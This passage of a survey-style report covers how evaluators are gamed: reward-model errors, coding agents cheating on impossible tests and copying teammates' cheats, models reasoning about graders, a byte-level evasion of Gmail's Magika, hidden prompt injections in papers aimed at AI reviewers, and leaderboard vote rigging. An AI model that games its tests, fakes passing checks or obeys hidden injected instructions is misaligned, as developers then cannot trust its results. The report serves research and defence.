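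Judges' accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict how often they accepted empty ones. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human markers almost as well as GPT-4o did (0.88 and 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement), yet it accepted more than four times as many empty answers. Size did not help either, since Qwen2.5-7B did far better on empty answers than Qwen2.5-72B.

When the researchers removed the question from the prompt and left only the response and the reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B's error rate fell from 88% to zero on school arithmetic and from 79% to 3% on competition maths. This suggests that a judge that sees all three may sometimes check whether the reference answers the question and overlook the response. That cannot fully explain the errors, because on natural reasoning the rate fell only from 62% to 50%.

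### Gibberish with a high reward

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) looked for high-scoring text that no ordinary policy would write. They had an attacking model answer a prompt, then used a fixed random table to replace each token (the numbered units that make up a language model's text) with another. This turned normal sentences into a jumble of word fragments and code. The reward model scored the jumble, and the attacking model received that score as its reward.

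The target was an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. The attack produced eight gibberish answers to each of 100 new prompts, and all 800 scored higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. The gibberish averaged 43.8 and GPT-5 averaged 17.5. Random tokens averaged −3.4, so the reward model does not give high scores to all nonsense. Against a second reward model, based on Qwen3, the attack beat GPT-5's answer 93% of the time.

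The search used only scores. With 10,000 training prompts and eight answers to each, one pass takes 80,000 scores, well within what a training run can handle. But Zhang and colleagues changed two things that normally keep a policy near readable text. They switched off the KL penalty, and the replacement table started the attacker's search from gibberish.

The second change probably matters more. An ordinary policy starts with readable answers that score fairly well. If it drifts towards nonsense, its scores fall, and training pushes it back long before it finds one of the rare patterns that score 40. The attacker started with an average score of −18.2, so it had no good answers to lose, and it improved only by finding higher-scoring gibberish. In another version of the attack, 2,048 tokens of gibberish scored above 30, but the first 1,792 tokens scored only about 7, so a policy that drifted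 into shorter stretches of such text would have gained little.

Zhang and colleagues report no ordinary training run that ended in such text. Their experiment shows that these errors exist and that a deliberate attacker can find them from scores alone. Unreadable text is more likely to emerge where the evaluator never reads it. The preamble generator's instructions, for example, became partly unreadable while the answers they produced still scored well.

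### Errors that harm, help or do nothing

Shang and colleagues, who proved that errors on very rare answers have little effect, also show that some errors a policy does reach are harmless, or even useful. In their simplified model, the push that an answer gets from each update is proportional to its probability times its advantage:

π(a) · (r(a) − average reward).

Suppose a policy has three answers to a question. It gives the correct one 2% of the time, a partly correct one 18% and a wrong one 80%. Their true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1. The table shows the first update to each answer under the true rewards and under three faulty reward models.

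| Rewards for correct, partly correct and wrong | Average reward | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong | Effect of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.8, −1 (true rewards) | −0.64 | +0.033 | +0.258 | −0.291 | |
| 1, 0.8, −0.9 | −0.56 | +0.031 | +0.244 | −0.275 | Almost none |
| 1, −1, −1 | −0.96 | +0.039 | −0.007 | −0.032 | Helps |
| 1, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.88 | +0.002 | −0.015 | +0.013 | Harms |

In the second row, the reward model overrates the wrong answer slightly. That answer still scores below average, so training still makes it rarer.

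The third row is surprising. Under the true rewards, the updates push the partly correct answer up eight times as strongly as the correct one, because the policy gives it nine times as often. If we follow the updates in small steps, the partly correct answer soon reaches 97% of responses and the correct one falls to 1%. The policy then improves very slowly, because the correct answer is too rare to have much influence. If the reward model mistakenly gives the partly correct answer −1, the same amount of training brings the correct answer to 50%.

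In the last row, the reward model still gives the correct answer the highest score, but it scores the wrong answer too high. The wrong answer is so common that its push on the policy is more than five times as strong as the correct answer's, so it becomes even more common as the correct answer gets rarer. If the wrong answer scored above 1, the reward would not favor moving away from it.

Developers usually test reward models by counting how often they prefer the better of two answers. By that measure, the reward models in the last two rows make the same single mistake, failing to prefer the partly correct answer to the wrong one. But one speeds up training and the other sends it in the wrong direction.

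The example assumes a single question and treats the three answers as unrelated. If the correct and partly correct answers are similar, learning one can help the policy learn the other. Shang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting instructions together. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for each sometimes led the policy to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only when it followed both taught it both. When the two were about equally easy, either reward scheme tended to work.

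The theory is less useful for choosing a reward model. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and compared the results with a measure of accuracy that ignores some harmless errors. This measure usually predicted success better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with success stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

### Which errors a policy can reach

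*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) presents RewardHackBench, a catalogue of reward-model errors. It contains 1,203 pairs of answers, each with one good answer and one that has a specific flaw. The flaws fall into 13 patterns. Five come from an existing benchmark, and the other eight concern law and compliance. For those eight, GPT-5-mini added the flaw to good answers while keeping their length about the same, and law students checked the results. The table shows how often eight open reward models failed to prefer the good answer.

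| Flaw | Average failure rate | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Removes necessary caveats | 40% | 23% to 79% |
| Omits part of a legal test | 38% | 21% to 54% |
| Follows the instruction badly (hand-written examples) | 34% | 13% to 57% |
| Answers a similar but different question | 33% | 10% to 55% |
| Follows an altered instruction | 32% | 4% to 57% |
| Adds real citations that do not support the point | 29% | 4% to 54% |
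| States false facts confidently | 28% | 19% to 38% |
| Invents sources | 23% | 2% to 66% |
| Adds legal jargon | 22% | 13% to 39% |
| Bends the reasoning towards what the user wants | 16% | 1% to 49% |
| Gives disclaimers instead of an answer | 13% | 1% to 36% |
| Contains subtle errors | 10% | 5% to 12% |
| Reverses the burden of proof | 3% | 0% to 13% |

These results come from testing reward models, not from a policy finding the flaws during training. A policy would learn to produce a flaw only if it already did so occasionally at the start of training and if the flaw raised its average reward across many prompts. A failure rate above 50% roughly indicates the second condition, though it ignores the size of the score differences. The rate exceeded 50% in 10 of the 104 combinations of reward model and flaw.

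Four of those ten involve answers that ignore the question or the instruction, which a competent policy rarely gives, so they may do little harm in training. The other six involve missing caveats, missing legal elements, invented sources and irrelevant citations. Language models make all of these mistakes even without being rewarded for them. One reward model, GRM-Llama-3.2, failed to prefer the version with caveats in 79% of pairs, and a policy trained on its scores could easily learn to sound more certain than it should.

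In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained policies and recorded what the policies learned. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B before and after training with a standard algorithm.

| Behaviour | Before | After training | After training with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees | 34% | 68% | 54% |
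| Average length of a summary, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 261 |
| Games the tests in coding tasks | 4% | 57% | 44% |

The starting model already did all of this to some degree. A habit that appears in 4% of answers turns up about 20 times in a batch of 512, so training has plenty of examples to reinforce. The KL penalty reduced the problem but left most of it.

It is less clear how much the gaming hurt the quality of the code. In Beigi and colleagues' main results, the trained policy solved more problems on hidden tests (37%) than the starting model (32%), although they describe true coding performance as collapsing below the starting model's. The policy may therefore have learned to program better and to cheat at the same time.

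They also trained a "Hacker", a policy meant to find exploits. It earned the reward model's score and lost reward whenever a second model, the Auditor, recognised an exploit from the reward model's internal activity. The Hacker therefore received more information than an ordinary policy, though still only as a number. After training on all three tasks, it gave in to users 69% of the time and gamed 60% of coding tasks, compared with 72% and 61% after ordinary training. Training a policy to look for exploits did not make these two more frequent, perhaps because the Hacker also had to get past the Auditor.

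Exploits also carried over between tasks. A Hacker trained only on coding gave in to users 59% of the time, up from 36%, although nothing in its training rewarded that. One trained only on agreeing with users gamed 28% of coding tasks, up from 4%. A developer who checks a policy only for exploits that its reward model is known to allow could miss those that carry over to other tasks.

### Agents that can read the tests

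Coding agents often have access to more than a reward, because they can read and run the tests that evaluate them. When an evaluator consists of tests, reading their code is equivalent to having a model evaluator's weights. The agent can look up the expected output and write a program that returns it, instead of having to find a flaw by chance.

To measure how often models game tests, researchers give them coding problems with a faulty test that no correct program can pass, so any program that passes must have gamed it. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of an Anthropic system card (the report an AI company publishes about a new model), Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of these impossible problems, and on 20% when the prompt told it not to. Both rates were lower than those of earlier Claude models. Anthropic separately reports what it saw while monitoring training.

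Models can also work out that they are being graded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for cases where a model's written reasoning discusses how it will be graded or rewarded. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing a later Anthropic system card, reports hidden awareness of grading in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where cheating was a high risk, and active exploitation in 6%. These figures are second-hand, and knowing about a grader is not the same as gaming it. But a policy that reasons about its evaluator no longer has to find flaws by chance, because it can guess what the grader checks and try that first, as a human attacker would.

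### Agents that see a teammate's cheat

An agent can also learn about an evaluator from which exploits worked for other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test. It could read and run the tests but was told not to tailor its code to them, and to stop and explain why if the task was impossible.

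When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could also see a record of their teammates' code, with each program labelled accepted or rejected. In the first round, when this record was still empty, 33% of them cheated. Vaid traced most of the increase to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When given that sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who were not given the sentence. The sentence made clear that only the visible tests counted, but it revealed no flaw in them.

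Once the record contained an accepted cheat, cheating became much more common in most models:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This may depend on the setting, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

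An accepted cheat could influence an agent by suggesting that the system allows cheating and by demonstrating a method that works. Acceptance labels matter, because a note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, but they don't fully explain the cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated anyway. Even honest failures had some effect. When agents saw six teammates submit correct code that failed the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none when the record was empty.

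Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours, with no labels. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid used only programming problems and planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the rates may be very different in ordinary work. In one real case, agents at OpenAI used exploits that other agents had suggested. However, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that they had probably started looking for ways to cheat before they found the suggestions.

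None of this involved training, because the models' weights stayed fixed. The effect was also fairly short-lived. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

The effect could last longer if developers trained on such work. An exploit that a policy would try 7% of the time when working alone would then appear in most of its samples, and each accepted cheat would earn a reward. Vaid leaves open whether this happens. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied the opposite order, with training first. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks made four open models cheat more, either because the prompt described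 the exploit or because earlier training had included facts about the coding environment. Agents from the second group passed their cheats on to other agents through shared code, notes and plans. Even small open models led stronger commercial models that had not gone through that training to cheat.

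## Tests and incidents on deployed systems

Operators of live evaluators rarely publish what attackers have tried. The public evidence comes from researchers who had permission to test, companies' own reports, and traces left by careless attackers. It covers an email filter, a large language model API, scientific peer review, and a chatbot leaderboard.

### Gmail's file classifier

Gmail checks attachments in stages. A quick scan looks for known malware, and then other software identifies the file type and passes the file to a scanner built for that type, such as a PDF scanner. Magika, a neural network that Google developed, does part of this sorting. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could get malware delivered by fooling the sorting stage. The Gmail team gave permission in advance.

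Gmail is a black box to people sending email, who can see only whether it delivers or blocks an attachment. But Google had released Magika as open-source software, including its weights. The researchers guessed that Gmail ran the same version and sent a few files through to check. Gmail behaved the same way as their own copy, and the weights turned out to be identical. Checking such a guess takes few queries, because the attacker only has to find out whether the hidden model is one they already have. The researchers could then compute gradients on their own computers and needed Gmail only for the final attempt.

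Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. In a test on 1,130 files of 113 types, changing five bytes was enough to make it misidentify 90% of them, though some of those changes would have broken the file. A second test covered seven common formats, including PDF and Word documents, and changed only bytes that don't affect how the file works. Changing 13 bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of these files, and changing more made it misidentify all of them.

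These percentages are for Magika alone. For Gmail as a whole, Nasr and colleagues describe one proof of concept, in which Gmail delivered a malicious PDF to a second account of theirs. They picked a PDF that popular antivirus scanners missed and removed its file extension, because Gmail also uses extensions to sort attachments. The file still opened normally on Ubuntu, but on other systems the recipient might have had to put the extension back. The test shows that an attacker could get malware through, but not how often this would work or whether any criminal had already done it.

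The attack bypassed the PDF scanner, the sophisticated part of the system, by fooling Magika, which decides which scanner receives each file. Suppose the PDF scanner catches 99% of the malicious PDFs it examines and the other scanners catch none. If Magika sends it only one malicious PDF in ten, Gmail catches 9.9% of them, and a perfect PDF scanner would raise that to only 10%. Google had good reasons for using Magika, which it says identified file types 12% better than the earlier rules and let 11% more files reach specialised document scanners. But those figures are for ordinary files, and Magika's developers had said publicly that they did not design it to resist attack.

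### The repair

One defense is to train a new copy of Magika and keep its weights private, which cut the success rate of attacks that changed ten bytes from 90% to 35%. But an attacker can train surrogate models on similar files and look for changes that fool all of them at once. As the number of surrogates grew, this attack became nearly as effective as one using the real weights.

Other defences had similar problems. Secretly changing which bytes the model reads made attacks harder, but the success rate still rose above 90% when attackers used up to 4,096 surrogates. Attackers could also reduce the work by sending probe files to find out which bytes mattered. Training the model on examples of attacks reduced its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the examples had up to ten changed bytes, and to below 90% with fifteen. Attackers succeeded almost every time when they changed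 more bytes than the training allowed for.

The version Google deployed scrambles the bytes with a secret key before they reach the model. It uses a single round of AES, a standard cipher that normally has at least ten. Changing one byte of the file then changes several bytes of the model's input, in a way the attacker can't predict without the key. More rounds would hide more, but they would also make files much harder for the model to classify. An attacker with 512 surrogates, each trained with a different key, succeeded about 20% of the time by changing 50 bytes. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

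This is much closer to Kerckhoffs's principle than hiding the weights is. The attacker can know the design and the training method, and the secret is a random key that nobody can guess from experience with similar systems. Replacing the key is still slower than in ordinary cryptography because it requires retraining the model.

The 20% figure has two important limits. Most common file formats have room for more than 1,000 harmless changes, so an attacker need not stop at 50, and Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the number of changed bytes is an imperfect measure of effort. The figure also applies only to transfer attacks. They found that querying the repaired model directly worked better, and anyone with two email accounts can send test files through Gmail, at least until Google detects the activity.

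Researchers do not often get a defence into a live system. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 security studies of language models sold as online services. Researchers had tested defences on production services at less than half the rate at which they tested attacks.

### Copying campaigns against Claude

The accusations that Anthropic made in February 2026, of 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, now look small. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes further campaigns to train other companies' models on Claude's answers:

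| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 (for one ten-day operation) |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 (for one ten-day operation) |
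| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

The periods differ, so the totals are not directly comparable. DeepSeek's daily rate, about 860,000 exchanges, was more than three times Moonshot's. In an earlier letter to two US senators, sent in June, Anthropic accused people linked to Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to the Taiwanese news site 台灣產經新聞網 (2026) in *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊*. This period overlaps with the one in the table, so adding the two Alibaba figures could count some exchanges twice.

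The letter's figures work out to about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. A per-account limit strict enough to stop such a campaign would therefore inconvenience many paying customers. Bans didn't stop the campaign either, because when Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another. Anthropic says it now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of that organisation's accounts together.

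According to Anthropic, three of the accused companies used Claude as a grader. Anthropic wrote in February that DeepSeek's grading tasks were for reinforcement learning. In the September report, it says that Zhipu had Claude judge its models' outputs and score and filter training data, and that Xiaomi had Claude judge the quality of certain answers. It doesn't say whether either company trained a policy directly on the scores. Using scores to filter data is more like best-of-n selection than like training on them directly.

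A policy trained on Claude's grades could learn to exploit Claude's mistakes as a judge, as can any policy trained against a judge. Anthropic doesn't say whether this happened. It also doesn't describe anyone copying Claude to practise raising the scores it gives, which is how an attacker might use a copy made with JudgeStealer. The accused companies had no reason to do that, because they wanted Claude's abilities and a grader that their own models had learned to fool would have been useless to them. These campaigns are relevant to evaluator gaming mainly because they show how many queries a determined customer can make.

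The counts come from Anthropic's own logs, and outsiders can't check them. Anthropic also has an interest, because it competes with these companies and supports export controls on AI chips. Three US security agencies support its account. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese companies of copying from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Their advisory contains at least one error, though. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied from between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out later in 2025.

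### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that 17 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) on the server arXiv contained hidden instructions to language models. Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* explains that the authors hid them in white or tiny text, which people can't see but a chatbot can read. The instructions asked for a favourable review and were aimed at reviewers who give a paper to a chatbot instead of reading it, often against the rules.

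Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for similar wording and found 18 such papers. Ten contained only a request for a positive review, three contained a request to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three had much longer prompts that listed strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Many of the instructions were nearly identical, which suggests that authors copied them from one another.

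The true number is probably higher. Lin searched for particular phrases, and authors could have hidden instructions in the version they sent to a conference and removed them before posting the paper publicly. The same searches found nothing on four other preprint servers.

These authors had one attempt and no useful feedback, because they couldn't tell from the reviews whether a chatbot had written them or whether the hidden text had made any difference. They could have practised on a public chatbot beforehand. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) reports that an instruction refined through repeated trials on a surrogate reviewer raised scores more reliably than a fixed one.

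It is unclear how well the instructions worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a small test of some of the real instructions on two papers that a leading conference had rejected. The chatbot ignored the request to leave out negatives. The request for a positive review had no visible effect, because the chatbot rated the papers very highly without it. In Lin's own test, the hidden text made no difference when the reviewer had asked the chatbot for criticism. But Lin also cites an experiment in which inserted text raised the average review score from 5.34 to 7.99.

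The best evidence that hidden text reaches real reviews comes from conference organisers, who have used the same technique to detect reviewers' use of AI. The organisers of two large AI conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, put hidden instructions in the papers they sent out for review, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). At NeurIPS, the instructions told a chatbot to include telltale phrases in its review. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, says it identified hundreds of reviewers who had used AI when they weren't allowed to.

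ICML punished these reviewers by rejecting their own submissions. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, connected to 398 reviewers. So hundreds of people gave a paper to a chatbot and submitted the result without noticing anything odd, which is what the people who hid instructions in papers were hoping for. This doesn't show that hidden text can get a paper accepted, because adding a harmless phrase to a review is easier than changing its verdict, and the reviewer may choose the score separately. No one has publicly identified a paper accepted because of a hidden instruction.

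One author of a paper with hidden text planned to withdraw it, while another defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers. Lin rejects this defence because a trap doesn't need to include a request for praise. In a 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), ICML also condemned such instructions, calling them scientific misconduct even though reviewers were forbidden to use language models. It compared them to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to take one. For 2026, ICML listed prompt injection among the abuses that can lead to "cascading desk rejections", in which authors' other submissions can also be rejected.

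Journal publishers disagree about whether reviewers may use AI. When Lin checked in July 2025, Elsevier prohibited it, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use if the reviewer disclosed it. Lin recommends that journals screen submissions automatically by comparing the text stored in a file with the text visible on the page.

The organisers' traps have also misled a NeurIPS reviewer. Sören Auer told The Transmitter that he initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had written the hidden text, and he changed his mind only after finding the same thing in a second paper.

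### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by votes. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site then fits a Bradley-Terry model, the same formula that underlies reward models, to the votes. On its scale, a lead of D points means that voters should prefer the higher-ranked model with probability

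1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

so a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 11 points means 51.6%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million of these comparisons in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that some companies privately tested several versions of a model and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before releasing Llama 4. The version on the leaderboard was also not necessarily the one the public could use.

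This is the contestant's problem from the theory of leaderboards, in which the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. The size of the effect is disputed. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found that private testing could add more than 100 points. LMArena, which operates the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation between versions, and that the real effect was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

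Considering luck alone, a rough calculation supports LMArena's figure. With 3,000 votes on evenly matched models, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest score among 50 equally good versions would be about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, above average. The effect is larger with fewer votes. LMArena also rejects the claim that the same model can get substantially different scores, because the two scores in question, 1069 and 1054, had overlapping margins of error. That is a fair reply, but one of those margins was ±27 points. If 27 equally good versions all had margins that wide, the highest score would be about 28 points too high.

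Any lead due to luck shrinks as new votes come in after release. If a developer tested more than ten versions of a model at once, LMArena has promised to label the model's score "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes. By then, the new votes should have removed much of the luck from the score.

More votes won't remove real differences between the versions. If one of the 27 has a style that Arena voters like, it will keep its lead however many people vote. LMArena thinks this is good because the site is helping developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues call it overfitting to the Arena. Which view is right depends on whether pleasing these voters is the same as being a better model, which neither side has measured.

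Two other disputes turn out to be smaller than they look:

- LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for the share of open models, and gave its own as 40.9%. The lower figure leaves out models such as Llama, whose weights are public but which are not fully open source. Singh and colleagues estimate that fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data and the other open-weight models 29.7%. Together that makes 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.
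- Singh and colleagues found that using more Arena data in training raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, an increase of 112%. LMArena points out that this was on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 questions with an LLM judge, so it doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since many of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, and LMArena is defending its own product. They also disagree about whether the rules were fair. LMArena says that its policy on testing unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every private result and to limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time, but LMArena agreed to neither in its reply.

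### Rigged votes

Someone could also game the Arena by voting dishonestly. The models are anonymous, but an attacker may be able to recognise one from its answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that about a thousand votes would be enough to move a model up or down the rankings if the site had no bot protection.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested attacks on about 1.7 million past votes and found that an attacker needed only hundreds of rigged votes to improve a model's position. The attacker made use of votes between other models, which can also affect the target model's rank because the site calculates all the scores together. Voting only for the target model would be slower. With more than 190 models on the site, any one of them appears in only about 1% of comparisons, so casting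 100 votes for it would mean going through about 10,000 comparisons.

Both results come from simulations or saved votes, so they show that the method could work, not that anyone has used it. The Arena's developers and the researchers who made the thousand-vote estimate worked together on countermeasures, including logins and bot tests. By the researchers' analysis, these make an attack much more expensive. Only LMArena's own records could show whether anyone had rigged votes before then.

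## Surveys of practitioners and collected cases

To find out how often people attempt attacks like the Gmail test and the hidden prompts, and which methods they choose, researchers have searched companies' logs and incident databases and questioned the people who build AI systems. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers use the easiest method that works, which is seldom a mathematical one. The team included staff of Meta and Norton, so it could describe systems that outsiders rarely see.

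### Phishing pages and spam

They first searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

They then asked a security company for the logs of its phishing detector, a set of image classifiers that looks for imitations of well-known websites. In July 2022, the detector flagged 9,174 pages as uncertain and sent them to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the classifiers. Most of the rest were unlike the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo.

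The 100 suspicious pages used simple tricks. Twenty-five showed the company's name in a different style, 23 had a blurred logo, and 16 left the name out. Phishers have used similar tricks for decades against software that reads text in images.

This is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weak evidence that sophisticated ones are rare. The analysts received only pages for which the detector's results were inconclusive, so the sample would have missed any attack good enough to produce a confident result. The researchers also picked out suspicious pages by eye, which is a poor way to find changes designed to be invisible. They acknowledge that only the attacker could know for certain how a page was made. In a 2023 talk on the same work, Apruzzese and colleagues answered the question "Do real attackers compute gradients?" with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

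Their account of Facebook's spam defences explains why trial and error is harder there than in most experiments. A post has to pass four layers, which check for automation, fake or stolen accounts, unusual behaviour and, last, forbidden content. Researchers usually attack only the content classifiers. A blocked spammer doesn't learn which layer blocked the post, and the same post can get different responses at different times. The first layer also blocks rapid repeated queries.

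A patient spammer could imitate an ordinary user, but Apruzzese and colleagues expect this to be rare because a single spam post earns little. That argument is weaker for someone with one valuable item, such as a paper under review or a model on a leaderboard.

### What counts as cheap

The most efficient attack depends on which resources the attacker needs to conserve. In a 2021 competition, contestants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. The detectors returned probabilities, and the organisers broke ties in favour of contestants who had made fewer queries. Four teams got every page past every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

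The first team's attack used the fewest queries, but the team had two people and finished on day 42, while the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. The 42 days overstate the winners' work, because they deliberately waited to see how others did. They said they first considered copying the detectors, which takes many queries, but dropped the idea when they saw how few the leader had used. The fourth team probably automated its attack, which would have used more queries and less labour. A criminal with plenty of accounts and little time might well prefer that method.

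Expertise also beat elaborate methods in a 2020 malware competition. The winning defence, which included a layer meant to stop attackers who learn from repeated queries, blocked 77% of the malware that contestants submitted. The winning attackers got all their samples past this and every other detector, mainly by embedding the malware in another program.

### Access in research and in practice

Evtimov and colleagues complained in 2020 that it was unclear how the standard threat model applied to real deployments. Apruzzese and colleagues later reviewed all 88 papers on attacks on machine learning, or defences against them, from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 to see what researchers were assuming. Of these, 89% tested only neural networks, 63% used images, and 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only 20% included a real deployed system, and none of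 those systems was like Facebook's, whose decisions users cannot see directly.

The review doesn't report how many papers gave the attacker the weights. Apruzzese and colleagues recorded what the weakest attacker in each paper knew and could see, but did not total the results because the assumptions came in too many combinations. The papers' own labels don't help much, because one paper's "black-box" attacker had no similar data to train a surrogate on, while another's already had models trained for the same task.

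*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who worked on AI systems. About a third (32.8%) said outsiders could submit inputs and see the outputs, but could not access the weights or training data. A quarter (25.1%) said outsiders had access to none of these. Only 4.1% said outsiders could both submit inputs and obtain the model itself, the access that a white-box attack on a classifier requires.

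The survey also asked how many queries were possible. The table compares the answers with the number of queries that published attacks needed, which Grosse and colleagues took from two earlier reviews.

| Queries | Practitioners who allow this many | Papers on fooling a model | Papers on copying a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | | |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
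| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | | |
| No answer | 19.1% | | |

The mismatch between the number of queries that attacks need and the number that systems allow is smaller than the table suggests. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker, because few systems set their limit in the range that most attacks need. But an attack that needs 600 queries also works on a system that allows a million. More than half of the systems that accept any queries allow at least 1,000, which is enough for most of the attacks on classifiers and for JudgeStealer's main experiment.

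The survey may also understate access. It counted clients together with employees, so a paying customer may be able to do more than these "outsiders". Nearly half (48.1%) of the practitioners fine-tuned models from third parties, and an attacker may be able to get the original model from the same source. But the survey covered AI systems of every kind, mostly in Europe and North America, and doesn't show how many were evaluators.

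The most recent picture comes from Zhou and colleagues. Their review of language model services, which covers work up to June 2026, lists 25 classes of attack and the access each one needs:

| Access needed | Classes of attack | Tested on a production service |
|---|---|---|
| Text in and out | 11 | 9 |
| Text, plus gradients from a surrogate | 1 | 1 |
| Probabilities of output words | 2 | 1 |
| Control of content the model reads, such as a web page | 3 | 3 |
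| Other, such as timing, training data or the provider's logs | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 25 | 22 |

None of the classes needs the target's weights, though this is partly because the review excluded attacks that modify open models' weights. One text-only method identifies the model behind an application. It distinguished 42 versions with over 95% accuracy after eight interactions, which would help an attacker find out whether the model's weights are public.

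Researchers now test real services much more often. Of the 70 attack and measurement studies in this review, 45 (64%) included a production service, compared with the 20% of papers that Apruzzese and colleagues found. The two reviews cover different fields, and some of the increase comes from easier access, because anyone can open an account with a language model provider. This review counts a class as tested if a single study tried it, regardless of the success rate or whether the provider has since fixed the problem. It has no class for gaming judges or reward models, so it is evidence about attackers' access, and only indirectly about evaluator gaming.

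### The case against robust models

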